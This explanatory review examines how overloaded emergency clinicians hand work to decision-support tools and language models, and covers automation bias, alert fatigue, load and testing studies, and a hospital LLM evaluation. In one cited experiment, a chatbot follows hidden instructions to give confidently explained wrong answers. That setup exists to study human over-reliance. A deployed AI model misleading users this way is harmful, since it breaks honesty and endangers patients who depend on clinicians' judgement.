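# Cognitive offloading to decision-support tools by overloaded clinicians in emergency and intensive care

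## Crowded emergency care and the tools clinicians hand work to

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as recall, synthesis or ranking, to a tool or another person. Doctors and nurses did this long before computers, using wall charts, checklists and colleagues. In high-acuity care (mainly emergency departments and intensive care units, where patients may deteriorate within minutes or hours), they increasingly use decision-support tools, which are software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. These tools range from simple alerts to language models. Clinicians are supposed to review each output by checking it against the patient and the record before acting on it or signing it. It is uncertain whether they still do this when the department is full. Overload might make clinicians rely on the tools more or less, and relying on a good tool can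 help patients.

On a hypothetical but ordinary evening shift, a physician has eight active patients, two of them in corridor beds. Within 15 minutes, four software tools each produce something that needs attention.

The first is a pop-up warning of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a 68-year-old man with a fast heart rate and a mild fever. The software does the detection by combining readings that the physician had not yet compared. To review the alert, the physician must go to the bedside, look for a source of infection and consider whether pain or bleeding would explain the heart rate just as well.

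A triage tool has put a 54-year-old woman with tiredness and slight breathlessness in the middle of a five-level urgency scale, behind six other people. Checking her ranking is awkward because the physician has never met her, and somebody would have to leave another patient to see her. But a check could matter. Glauser, in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, points out that doctors often misdiagnose a clot in the lungs because it causes vague symptoms like fatigue.

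For a third patient, a young man with abdominal pain and blood results that don't fit together, the physician types a summary into a language model and gets back eight possible diagnoses. The physician has handed over the task of recalling what the illness could be, which such models now do well. In several experiments, one model outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. To review the list, the physician has to compare each diagnosis with the findings, look up the unfamiliar ones, and remember what the summary left out.

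Finally, the physician receives a note drafted by software that listened to the consultation with a fourth patient. The note reads well, but the physician can check it only against a memory of the conversation, which fades with every new patient. The note may contain "no chest pain" when the patient described pain that had stopped an hour earlier.

Each of these checks is fairly easy, but there are many of them. If each of the eight patients generated four outputs and each output took two minutes to check, review alone would take 64 minutes. For comparison, Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Glauser that when an ambulance crew brings someone in, clinicians have about three minutes to read the chart before they must start making decisions.

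### Offloading, reliance and error

Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited working memory and attention, and overload is demand beyond that limit. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates load caused by the complexity of the case from load caused by how information and work are organised, such as duplicated data or a bad interface. A tool can lower one and raise the other. The sepsis alert may spare the physician a search through the chart, but it also interrupts their current task.

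Offloading is not in itself an error. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, told Glauser about a patient who developed swelling under the skin while taking a particular drug. Kareemi consulted OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool that cites its sources, and got alternative drugs, their doses and the risk that the swelling would come back. He also stressed that physicians should verify such answers, for example by clicking through to the sources. A physician who does that has offloaded the recall but still reviewed the result. A physician who takes the first drug on the list because the answer looks competent has stopped judging independently whether the output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the case, which Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading. The two physicians might well prescribe the same drug, so a reviewer could not tell from the prescription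 alone which of them had checked.

Automation researchers use two terms for failures of review. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, most likely when the system is usually right and the person has other tasks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links automation bias particularly to time pressure and high workload, both of which are normal in an emergency department. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce mental burden, but clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit.

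The resulting mistakes come in two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as treating the 68-year-old for sepsis when he is bleeding. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. This can happen without the physician reading any output, if they take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Glauser recounts an investigation by STAT News, a health news outlet, into a sepsis algorithm whose developers had included antibiotic use as a predictor of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, so the alert sometimes came only after the order and could not help a clinician who was waiting for it before deciding to treat.

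Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a tool is right 19 times out of 20, a physician who accepts all its advice will be right 95% of the time but will repeat every one of its errors, while one who rejects all of it will avoid those errors but lose the 19 good pieces of advice. Judging whether clinicians rely on a tool well therefore requires knowing which of its outputs were wrong, not just how often clinicians accepted them.

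### Who asks for the output, and what it costs to refuse

Two features of these tools are more useful for understanding review than the technology or clinical purpose by which developers usually describe them: whether the clinician must seek the output or it arrives unasked, and whether accepting it takes less effort than rejecting it. In a typical set-up, the four tools from the shift compare as follows.

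| Tool | Work handed over | Sought or unasked | Easier to accept or to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis pop-up | Detection | Unasked | Reject: one click closes it, while acting on it means tests and treatment |
| Triage score | Ranking | Unasked | Accept: the queue follows the score unless somebody changes it |
| Language model's list of diagnoses | Recall | Sought | Roughly even: the physician can ignore the list as easily as borrow from it |
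| Drafted note | Recall and synthesis | Sought once, when the physician switches the software on; after that a draft follows each consultation | Accept: a signature, against rewriting the text |

These positions depend as much on how a hospital configures a tool as on the technology. A sepsis alert that was easy to reject becomes easy to accept if the hospital attaches a pre-ticked set of orders and requires a typed reason for dismissing it, even though the algorithm is the same. Greengrass discusses a related idea, correctability, which is whether a clinician who recognises an error can correct or override it without disproportionate effort.

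Clinicians are likely to dismiss an output that arrives unasked and is easy to reject, including when it is right. Martin compared closing the pop-ups in a patient's record to "a sword fight", and Kerstin de Wit, an emergency medicine professor in Canada, told Glauser that electronic records have a history of warnings that people ignore. These are two physicians' impressions, not a measured rate. When an output is easy to accept, as with the triage score and the drafted note, the likely failure is that clinicians accept it without reviewing it. Clinicians who seek an output themselves at least start with a question, which gives them something to compare the answer to, but asking takes time.

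The absence of an alert also belongs in this scheme. Clinicians receive it without asking, and accepting it takes no effort. Greengrass warns that they must not treat it as evidence that a diagnosis is absent.

### How full the departments are

Much of the crowding in emergency departments comes from boarding, the practice of keeping patients in the department after the hospital has admitted them, typically because no ward bed is free or too few staff are on duty. *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* describes how boarded patients occupy beds and staff time, and often the more private rooms, so clinicians treat new arrivals in hallways and curtained spaces.

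A&E in England had its busiest month on record in October 2026, with more than 2.5 million attendances, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*. More than 170,000 people spent over 12 hours in an emergency department that month, according to Church (2026) in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, published by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM). A year earlier the count was 164,880, or one in nine patients at major departments, according to RCEM's *'It's a political failure'* (2025). The count was higher than in either October in January 2026, when 192,168 people, or 13.1% of those who attended, spent more than 12 hours in the department from arrival, according to NHS Providers. Waits of 12 hours or more after the decision to admit, which are counted separately, reached 71,517, the highest since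 the series began in 2010.

American figures look similar. Janke and colleagues studied 492,135 patients admitted to general medical services at 17 health systems and found that 53.6% boarded for at least four hours, according to HealthDay's *ED boarding time varies considerably across hospitals* (2026). Janke calls boarding "endemic" in University of Michigan's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care*. A larger study, covering 46 million emergency visits that ended in admission at 1,500 hospitals between 2017 and 2024, found a lower share of four-hour boarding, about 35% in winter, probably partly because it included a broader mix of patients and hospitals. By 2024, nearly 5% of patients admitted in the peak winter months and 2.6% of those admitted in other months waited a full day for a bed, according to University of Michigan Health's *Wait times for emergency hospitalization keep getting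 higher*.

Emergency departments can become more crowded even when visits fall. *Emergency Department Overcrowding Despite Lower Post-Pandemic Volumes* compares 2019 with 2024 at several hospitals where visits had fallen. The median wait to see a physician still rose from 51 to 58 minutes, occupancy rose by 8%, and the median stay of admitted patients grew by more than six hours.

These figures count patients and hours but don't measure cognitive load, so the link between a full department and an overloaded physician is an inference, though a plausible one. Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, describe emergency clinicians as making rapid decisions on limited information, often under cognitive overload. They propose AI as a partial remedy, to gather information from the record, support decisions and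 give clinicians feedback on how their patients fared.

### How many clinicians use AI

Estimates of adoption run from under a third to over four-fifths, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions.

*Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare*, from the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), is the source of the figure that 16% of UK doctors use AI tools daily and another 15% weekly. The percentages are accurate for the survey's respondents, but applying them to all UK doctors is a stretch. The college emailed 18,808 of its clinically active members and fellows in June 2025, and only 571, about 3%, answered this question. Emergency physicians also have a separate college. Of those who answered, 33% used AI in clinical practice rarely and 30% never. A finding more directly relevant to review is that 69% were using personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft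 Copilot for clinical questions, but only 305 people answered that item, so it should not be read as 69% of physicians. The college's January report on the subject, RCP (2026), lists over-reliance on automated outputs among the risks that designers of digital systems often overlook.

The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The underlying report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the same figure "awareness or use". It combines the 72% who had brought at least one AI application into their practice with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 72% figure is therefore the better measure of use, and it is still a steep rise from 48% in 2024. Most of this use is paperwork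 and reading. The most common use was summarizing research and care standards, at 39%, while 28% used AI to summarize charts and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

Two surveys focused on emergency physicians. One of them, *Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians* (Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026), found that 80.1% of 362 Japanese respondents had used language models by the summer of 2025. Nearly half of the users did so daily. The most common purpose was personal, but 43% of users, or roughly a third of the whole sample, used the models for clinical decision support. This use was more common among younger physicians.

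Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed members of the American College of Emergency Physicians between September 2024 and February 2025. The 658 respondents were about 2% of the membership, and people with strong views on AI may well have been more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 61% used some AI in clinical work, and 31% used tools from outside their hospital's systems, most often language models like ChatGPT. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 22% had AI decision support from their hospital and 18% had software that drafts notes. All of these figures are probably too low by now, given how fast the AMA's figure rose between 2024 and 2026.

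Another reason to suspect an undercount is that physicians may be unaware of tools they did not ask for. Shy and colleagues asked whether the respondent's health system used AI to run the emergency department, such as for triage or bed management. Of the 658 respondents, 26 reported AI triage, but 380 (58%) were not sure whether their system used any such operational tool. Although physicians know when they have opened a chatbot, many apparently do not know whether software helped decide which patient they would see next, and they can hardly review a ranking if they do not know that software produced it.

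## Why overload leads people to hand over mental work

When a mental task gets hard, people look for something outside the mind to do part of it. They tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, and they set phone reminders instead of trying to remember appointments. Both examples come from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), a review of what triggers this behaviour and how it affects thinking afterwards. Risko and Gilbert explain the trigger through metacognition, people's monitoring and control of their own thinking. On this account, people offload because of how they judge the task, themselves and the aid, and any of those judgements can be wrong.

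### How people choose between thinking and an aid

The physician on the evening shift, described earlier, has a young patient with abdominal pain and blood results that don't fit together. Listing the possible causes is slow and noticeably effortful because the physician has seven other patients to keep in mind. They have some sense of how likely they are to think of the right diagnosis unaided, and of how likely the language model is to include it. If using the model seems easier or more accurate, they open it. This judgment doesn't have to be deliberate and may take only a second or two.

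In simplified form, a person uses the aid when

A decision aid is worth using when the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the value of being right, is greater than the effort of using the aid minus the effort of doing without it.

Overload makes unaided thinking more tiring, because working memory is already full, and also less accurate. Both changes make a decision-support tool more attractive, so a physician who uses software more when the department fills up isn't necessarily lazy or credulous. But using the tool also takes effort, because somebody has to type the summary and check the list of diagnoses, and overload makes both harder. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a busy clinician will use a particular tool more or less, and in one emergency department trial, use of the tool fell during shifts. Much depends on how much work the tool involves, which is far less for an automatic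 alert than for a chatbot.

Laboratory tasks show that people use reminders more when their memory is under load. In a typical task, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a screen in order, while remembering that a particular circle, such as circle 3, must go to the top. They can rely on memory or move circle 3 next to the top edge at the start as a reminder. Participants set many more reminders when they have three such instructions to remember than when they have one, and also when arithmetic questions keep interrupting them. In these conditions they also forget more if the experimenter forbids reminders. Emergency physicians also have much to remember and are often interrupted, although their work is very different from this task.

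*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* reports four experiments in which participants learned pairs of words and could save some of them on a computer. They could consult the saved pairs on half of the test questions. Participants saved the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their own memory predicted whether they looked up the saved answer.

People's beliefs about an aid also affect how much they use it. Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, describe earlier research in which people could turn a knob to rotate a picture instead of rotating it mentally. They used the knob less when they believed it was unreliable, even if that belief was false. In a follow-up, people offloaded more when told to aim for accuracy than when told to aim for speed. This result fits poorly with the idea that time pressure makes people turn to tools. Turning a knob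 takes time, and someone in a rush may prefer a quick guess.

### Misjudging one's own ability

The comparison above depends on what people believe about their accuracy, so a person who misjudges their own ability will offload too much or too little. Suppose someone remembers 55% of instructions unaided and all of them with reminders. An experimenter awards 10 points for each instruction remembered unaided and fewer for each one remembered with a reminder. Relying on memory therefore earns an average of 5.5 points per instruction. If the reward with a reminder is 6 points, the person should take the reminder, and if it is 5 they should rely on memory. Someone who wrongly believes they remember only 40% will take the reminder at 5 points and lose an average of half a point each time. Someone who believes they remember 70% will refuse it at 6 points and lose the same amount.

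In experiments of this design, young adults usually use more reminders than would earn them the most points, and they tend to underestimate their memory. Praise and easy practice rounds make them more confident and less keen on reminders without improving their memory. Overconfidence can also do harm by leading people to set too few reminders. In a related experiment without points, older adults overrated their memory and did worse than younger adults, even though they could set as many reminders as they liked.

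Misjudgement doesn't explain all of the excess. Participants made overconfident by praise and easy practice still used more reminders than they should have. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess without removing it, so part of it probably comes from a dislike of mental effort. Habit matters too. People who first had to use reminders, or do without them, tended to carry on the same way once they had a choice. A hospital that trains new doctors with a tool switched on may be creating a similar habit, though a few sessions of a circle-dragging task are weak evidence for that.

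Some evidence also counts against a simple link between confidence and offloading. *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (Richmond et al., 2024) found that people who underrated their memory didn't offload more often, and neither did people with low working-memory capacity, whether the task was to remember past information or to remember to do something later. It may be easier to predict which situations lead to offloading than which people will do it.

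Emergency clinicians notice that they get overloaded. For *Emergency Clinicians' Perceived Consequences of High Cognitive Load on Patient Care* (2026), 92 American emergency clinicians, three-quarters of them physicians, rated how high load affects their work on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The average was −29.5 for diagnosis and −26.1 for treatment. Clinicians with 11 or more years of experience rated the harm about the same as the others did but thought it happened more often, in 10 percentage points more of their shifts for diagnosis, 13 for treatment and 22 for communication with patients. The researchers had expected them to report fewer problems, since experience turns many tasks into routine. Experienced clinicians may carry more of the department's work, or they may be better at noticing their mistakes. All the respondents had volunteered for further surveys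 after an earlier study, and they reported only their impressions; nobody measured their performance.

A clinician who knows that busy shifts lead to worse diagnoses may still not notice that the current diagnosis is going wrong. Greengrass points out that load and fatigue weaken metacognition as well as ordinary reasoning, so clinicians may not recognise their own uncertainty, or may fail to reconsider when a finding contradicts the working diagnosis. If that is right, overload damages the judgement clinicians need to decide when to use a tool and when to distrust it.

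### Sharing an attention task with an algorithm

Most of the experiments above gave people somewhere to store their own information. Wahn and colleagues wanted to know whether people working near the limit of their attention would let an algorithm do part of the task.

In one experiment, 52 students each sat in front of a screen with 19 objects, six of which lit up as targets. Each student chose how many targets to track, from none to six. All the objects then turned the same grey and moved around for 11 seconds, and the student then had to point out the chosen targets. Students gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. After 25 rounds alone, they did 50 rounds with a "computer partner", which tracked whichever targets they had left and never made a mistake.

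Working alone, the students chose to track 3.4 targets on average, close to the four or so that people can manage. With the computer, they tracked 2.4 themselves and handed over one more. Their accuracy on the targets they kept rose from 93–94% to 97%. The half who learned in advance that the computer was flawless kept slightly fewer targets than the other half, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

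The students would have scored highest by handing over every target, since the computer would have earned all six points every time. But they lost very little by tracking two or three themselves, about 0.06 points per target at 97% accuracy. Wahn and colleagues suggest that students kept some targets because they would have been bored just watching, or felt they should do the task they had come to do. Not everyone offloaded targets, and in the group that knew nothing about the computer's accuracy, 11 of 26 students said they hadn't changed their behaviour at all.

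A small finding about monitoring is perhaps more relevant to hospitals. In the same group, 19% of the students said they had watched the computer's choices for a few rounds to find out how accurate it was, and nobody reported watching throughout. Stopping did them no harm because the computer was perfect. But a tool that is wrong once in 20 times will pass five checks in a row 77% of the time, so a clinician who tests a new tool on a handful of patients can easily conclude that it is never wrong.

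Wahn and colleagues warn that the stakes in their study were low and that the results don't carry over to high-stakes settings such as medical decisions. In the comparison above, the value of being right multiplies the difference in accuracy, so higher stakes should make people offload more if they think the tool is more accurate than they are, and less if they think it is less accurate.

Another limitation, more important for overload, is that the researchers never varied the load. Everyone did the same demanding task, so the experiment shows that people will share such a task with an algorithm, but not whether they share more as the demands increase. The students also always worked alone first, so they might have tracked fewer targets later because they were tired. That seems unlikely, since 32 people in an earlier study did 100 rounds without a partner and didn't start tracking fewer targets.

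### Cognitive surrender

The students could hand over a target without judging whether the computer's answer made sense, but a language model returns an answer with reasons, which the user is supposed to evaluate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer as one's own without evaluating it. They reserve "offloading" for cases where the person hands over part of the task and keeps reasoning. Nave's example, in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), is a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge. Surrender is close to what Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading, and in the broader sense of the term it is offloading without review.

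Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a coffee and a biscuit cost £3.30 together, and the coffee costs £3 more than the biscuit. Many people say the biscuit costs 30p, but it costs 15p. Participants could ask a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short and confident explanation either way.

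In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access used it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. People with access were also more confident (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

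The 80% figure probably overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer, so a participant who read the explanation carefully and was convinced counts the same as one who copied the number.

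The second experiment added time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but participants opened it on 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without it. With the limit, they followed bad advice no more often (72% against 75%) and good advice less often (67% against 80%). The limit did make people worse at the puzzles. On a single question without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, participants who had opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

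When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they did find more surrender under time pressure. They looked at puzzles where the chatbot had given someone a wrong answer. Overall, people adopted the wrong answer in 73% of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 20%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%. Under time pressure, successful rejections fell to 6% and failed ones rose to 14%, which leaves about 80% where people adopted the wrong answer. Much of the change came from people who rejected the advice but couldn't find the right answer in time. Some may not have answered at all, since Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a mistake. Their estimate is also very imprecise, with odds of surrender between 1.03 and 9.9 times as high under time pressure. The results are fairly weak evidence that time pressure makes people more credulous, and better evidence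 that it makes them less able to correct an error.

Payment combined with feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. People can evidently check better when they have a reason to and can see the results. Even so, they answered correctly only 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question without it. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, it is unclear which of them helped. This matters for hospitals because an emergency physician may never learn what became of a patient, and almost never learns it within seconds.

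### Thinking and testing in a San Francisco emergency department

None of these experiments involved physicians at work. The best field evidence on how overload affects physicians' thinking comes from *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026), which studied 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between July 2017 and June 2019. The hospital's electronic record logged the time of every order and note edit to the second.

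Their model treats diagnosis as a search along a line for the patient's condition, which could at first be anywhere on it. With each piece of information, the physician learns which half of the remaining stretch contains the condition, so after n pieces the stretch is 1/2ⁿ of the original line. The physician can get a piece of information by thinking or by ordering a test, and with either method each further piece is harder to get than the last. Load makes information harder to get by thinking but not by testing.

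Suppose that a physician with few patients thinks through three steps and then orders two tests, which narrows the line to 1/32 of its length. With many patients, the same physician might think through one step and order three tests, which narrows it only to 1/16, so they know less despite testing more. They will also choose different tests. Three steps of thought can lead to any of eight stretches of the line, each with its own best test, so the first test can be quite specific. One step can lead to only two stretches, so the physician orders a broad test that suits many patients.

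The physician can also admit the patient to the hospital. Admission limits the damage from a wrong treatment but has its own cost, so it makes more sense the less the physician knows. In the model, the best level of admission is 1/2ⁿ⁺³, which doubles when the physician has one less piece of information.

Other explanations for extra testing would produce a different pattern. If busy physicians simply became more cautious, the model implies that they would both think more and test more. But the result depends on thinking and testing being substitutes, so it might not hold for conditions where a test is useful only to a physician who has already thought hard about what to look for.

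#### Measuring load

The researchers used information from before the physician got involved, such as age, vital signs, main complaint and triage score, to predict how demanding each patient would be. They predicted the number of orders, the time spent on notes and the number of specialist consultations, and combined these into one score. A physician's load at a given moment was the sum of the scores for all the other patients for whom they had placed an order, worked on a note or made an admission decision in the previous 90 minutes of the shift. The sum excluded the patient in question because a complicated patient would otherwise have raised both the load and the number of tests, making the two appear related for that reason alone. Windows of 60 and 120 minutes gave similar results.

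Patients in this department were matched to physicians almost at random, which matters because a comparison of busy and less busy physicians could mislead if the busy ones got sicker patients. Physicians took the next patient from a board that showed the main complaint and the triage score, and they usually picked the most urgent one who had waited longest. A physician's load therefore depended mostly on who happened to arrive that day. Handel and colleagues describe two patients with abdominal pain who came in on two different Fridays, both between 8 and 9 a.m. and with the same triage score. Both saw the same resident (a doctor in specialist training) in the second hour of a ten-hour shift, but the resident had far more other work on one of those Fridays.

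The main analysis compares the same physician under different loads, seeing patients with the same complaint and triage score at the same time of day and stage of the shift. In a check, the researchers found that a set of patient characteristics explained 18% of the variation in how many tests patients received, but less than 0.5% of the variation in how inclined the assigned physician was to order tests.

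#### What changed under load

| Outcome | Comparison of load | Change under heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests in each batch of orders | Top fifth against bottom fifth | 9% more |
| The 25 most common tests | Top fifth against bottom fifth | 19% more |
| All rarer tests | Top fifth against bottom fifth | 16% fewer |
| Time spent editing the patient's notes | Top fifth against bottom fifth | 23% less |
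| Diagnostic tests over the whole visit | Top tenth against bottom tenth | 42% more |
| Chance of admission to the hospital | Top tenth against bottom tenth | 28% higher |

The figures for common and rare tests are from the paper's introduction; its detailed results put them at 18% and 17%. Much of the overall rise in testing happened in the busiest fifth. Medication orders, which need less diagnostic thought, didn't change. For chest pain, physicians with heavier workloads ordered more chest imaging and troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle. For abdominal pain, they ordered more standard blood panels and scans. A physician might order these tests for almost anyone with the same complaint.

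Handel and colleagues also estimated how far the first tests narrowed down the diagnosis, by looking at which final diagnoses usually followed each test. Tests that physicians chose under heavy load narrowed it less, as the model predicts, but a typical increase in load (one standard deviation) raised the number of plausible diagnoses remaining by only about 0.7%. The changes in testing and admission were much larger.

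The additional admissions seem to have been mostly unnecessary, or at least cautious. Patients admitted because of high load were about half as likely as the average admitted patient to have the second most urgent triage score, and about half as likely to have abnormal vital signs. The rate of return within 30 days didn't change. A full department doesn't explain the admissions, since the department was above 80% of capacity in fewer than 10% of the observations. Handel and colleagues think physicians who were less sure of the diagnosis preferred not to risk sending someone home. There were too few deaths to tell whether patients did better or worse.

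Handel and colleagues didn't study this, but in a more crowded hospital, extra admissions could lead to still more. If no ward bed is free, an admitted patient boards in the emergency department and adds to the load of physicians who are already admitting too readily.

The researchers then simulated assigning each new patient to the physician on duty with the lowest current load. Tests fell from 4.55 to 3.76 per visit, which they report as an 18% reduction, and the admission rate fell 7%, from 23.8% to 22.2%. The simulation added no staff and barely changed which types of clinician saw the patients. The reductions were this large because the heaviest loads have the largest effects, and sharing out patients removes many of those loads. However, nobody has tried this on real patients here, and the calculation assumes that much else would stay the same. For instance, a physician who clears patients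 quickly would keep receiving new ones and might reasonably decide to slow down. Handel and colleagues call the simulation suggestive.

#### How far the finding reaches

The study shows that medical professionals hand over diagnostic work when they have too much to do, in a real department where their decisions have consequences. Handel and colleagues call them "experts", which is slightly generous, since residents were the main clinician for about two-thirds of the visits, and those in their first two years of training for 42%. The sample was too small to show whether senior physicians respond differently.

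It is also less certain that physicians ran short of attention. About 86% of the variation in the load measure came from how many patients a physician had, and only 14% from how complicated they were. A physician with ten patients has less time for each as well as less working memory, and the data can't separate the two. Ordering a standard set of tests saves time, because it is quick and the results come back while the physician is with somebody else. The researchers also inferred thinking from the tests physicians chose, because they couldn't observe it directly. Under their model, asking a colleague counts as thinking because it doesn't appear in the test orders, although most accounts would treat it as a clear case of offloading.

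Most importantly, these physicians handed work to laboratories and scanners. The data end in June 2019, years before they could have typed a case into a chatbot. A blood test provides new information about the patient, while a language model mostly reworks what the physician has told it, so neither can fully replace the other. Handel and colleagues did not model whether physicians with heavy workloads rely more or less on decision aids, and they recommend studying it. A physician who orders a standard set of tests because thinking has become harder would probably also welcome a ready-made list of diagnoses. But a chatbot takes longer to use than a pre-set order, so the physician may prefer the pre-set order.

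The result for notes may be the most relevant to current tools. At the time, physicians had to write their notes themselves, and under heavy load they spent 23% less time editing them. They also returned to the notes slightly more often, which made up for a little of the lost time. If the same pressure applies to a note that software has already drafted, physicians will save time by reviewing it less, because little other work on the note remains.

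### Sensible economy or bias

In Handel and colleagues' model, the physician makes the best choice at every step. The extra tests and admissions are a sensible response when thinking takes more effort, so on this view overload causes waste even though no one is biased. Shaw and Nave likewise say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

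Their own numbers support this. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants in the first experiment would average about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without one. If people kept behaving the same way, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is so low because people are bad at these puzzles. A physician who gets most diagnoses right unaided has much more to lose from bad advice and would need a far more accurate tool to benefit.

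The evidence for bias is that people's reliance on help doesn't closely match how much they need it or how accurate it is. Participants in the reminder experiments paid for help they didn't need, even when they were overconfident. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but not nearly well enough.

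Handing over mental work can also be sensible for the physician but bad overall, because other people bear some of the consequences. Ordering a scan instead of thinking for ten minutes saves the physician's attention, but the patient gets the radiation and the wait, and someone else pays for the scan.

Using a tool and skipping the review of its output need separate justifications. Overload is a decent reason to use a good tool and to give its advice more weight than on a quiet night, because the physician's own accuracy has probably fallen while the software's has not. Whether it makes sense to skip the review depends on how often the tool is wrong, how bad the errors are and how long a check takes. If a tool is wrong once in 20 outputs and each check takes two minutes, a physician will spend about 40 minutes for every error found, even if the checks never miss one. That time is well spent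 if the errors are missed clots in the lung, but not if they are clumsy phrases in a note. A physician who stops checking for clumsy phrases on a busy night but still checks for missed clots is using scarce attention well. Dropping both checks because the queue is long is automation bias, even if the reason is understandable.

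## When busy clinicians stop using the tool

A physician who is short of time can also save effort by not opening the tool. In one emergency department, use of an accurate tool fell steeply over the course of a shift. If overload simply made people rely on software, use should have risen or at least held steady.

### The SHAKED evaluation

SHAKED is a decision-support tool built on several language models. Researchers evaluated it for four weeks in a tertiary hospital's busy emergency department and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises their findings. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

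Use of SHAKED nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that effect is the same every hour, a physician with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has about a 21% chance after four hours and about a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil treats these two declines as one, but they are probably different. Shifts presumably didn't get longer between the first week and the fourth, so hours on shift can't explain a decline over the whole study. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have found after a few dozen tries that they rarely learned anything new from the tool.

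Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue and adds that clinicians abandon inessential software when rooms fill up. That may be right, but Yesil gives no data on fatigue, crowding or cognitive load, and hours on shift don't measure any of them. A physician in the seventh hour might have ten patients, or might have stopped taking new ones and be writing up the last three. Time of day could produce the same pattern if most shifts start when the department is quiet. So could changes in the work, since physicians diagnose new patients early in a shift and deal with test results, discharges and handovers later, when advice may be less useful. Separating these explanations would require a comparison like that of Handel and colleagues, who looked at the same physicians at the same stage of a shift under different loads.

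Physicians dropped SHAKED selectively. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Yesil thinks they kept it for complex decisions where it spared them the most thought. A simpler possibility is that it saved them some typing, since a radiology request needs a written summary anyway.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation times could have been due to chance (P = 0.077). These results are weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because physicians often weren't reading it. The 99% figure is also less informative than it seems, because a reviewer can approve a suggestion that the physician would have thought of anyway. If most of SHAKED's output was like that, physicians lost very little by ignoring it.

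### Alert fatigue

Someone had to open SHAKED to use it, whereas alerts appear unprompted. Clinicians override most alerts, meaning they proceed with the order anyway. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% in the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

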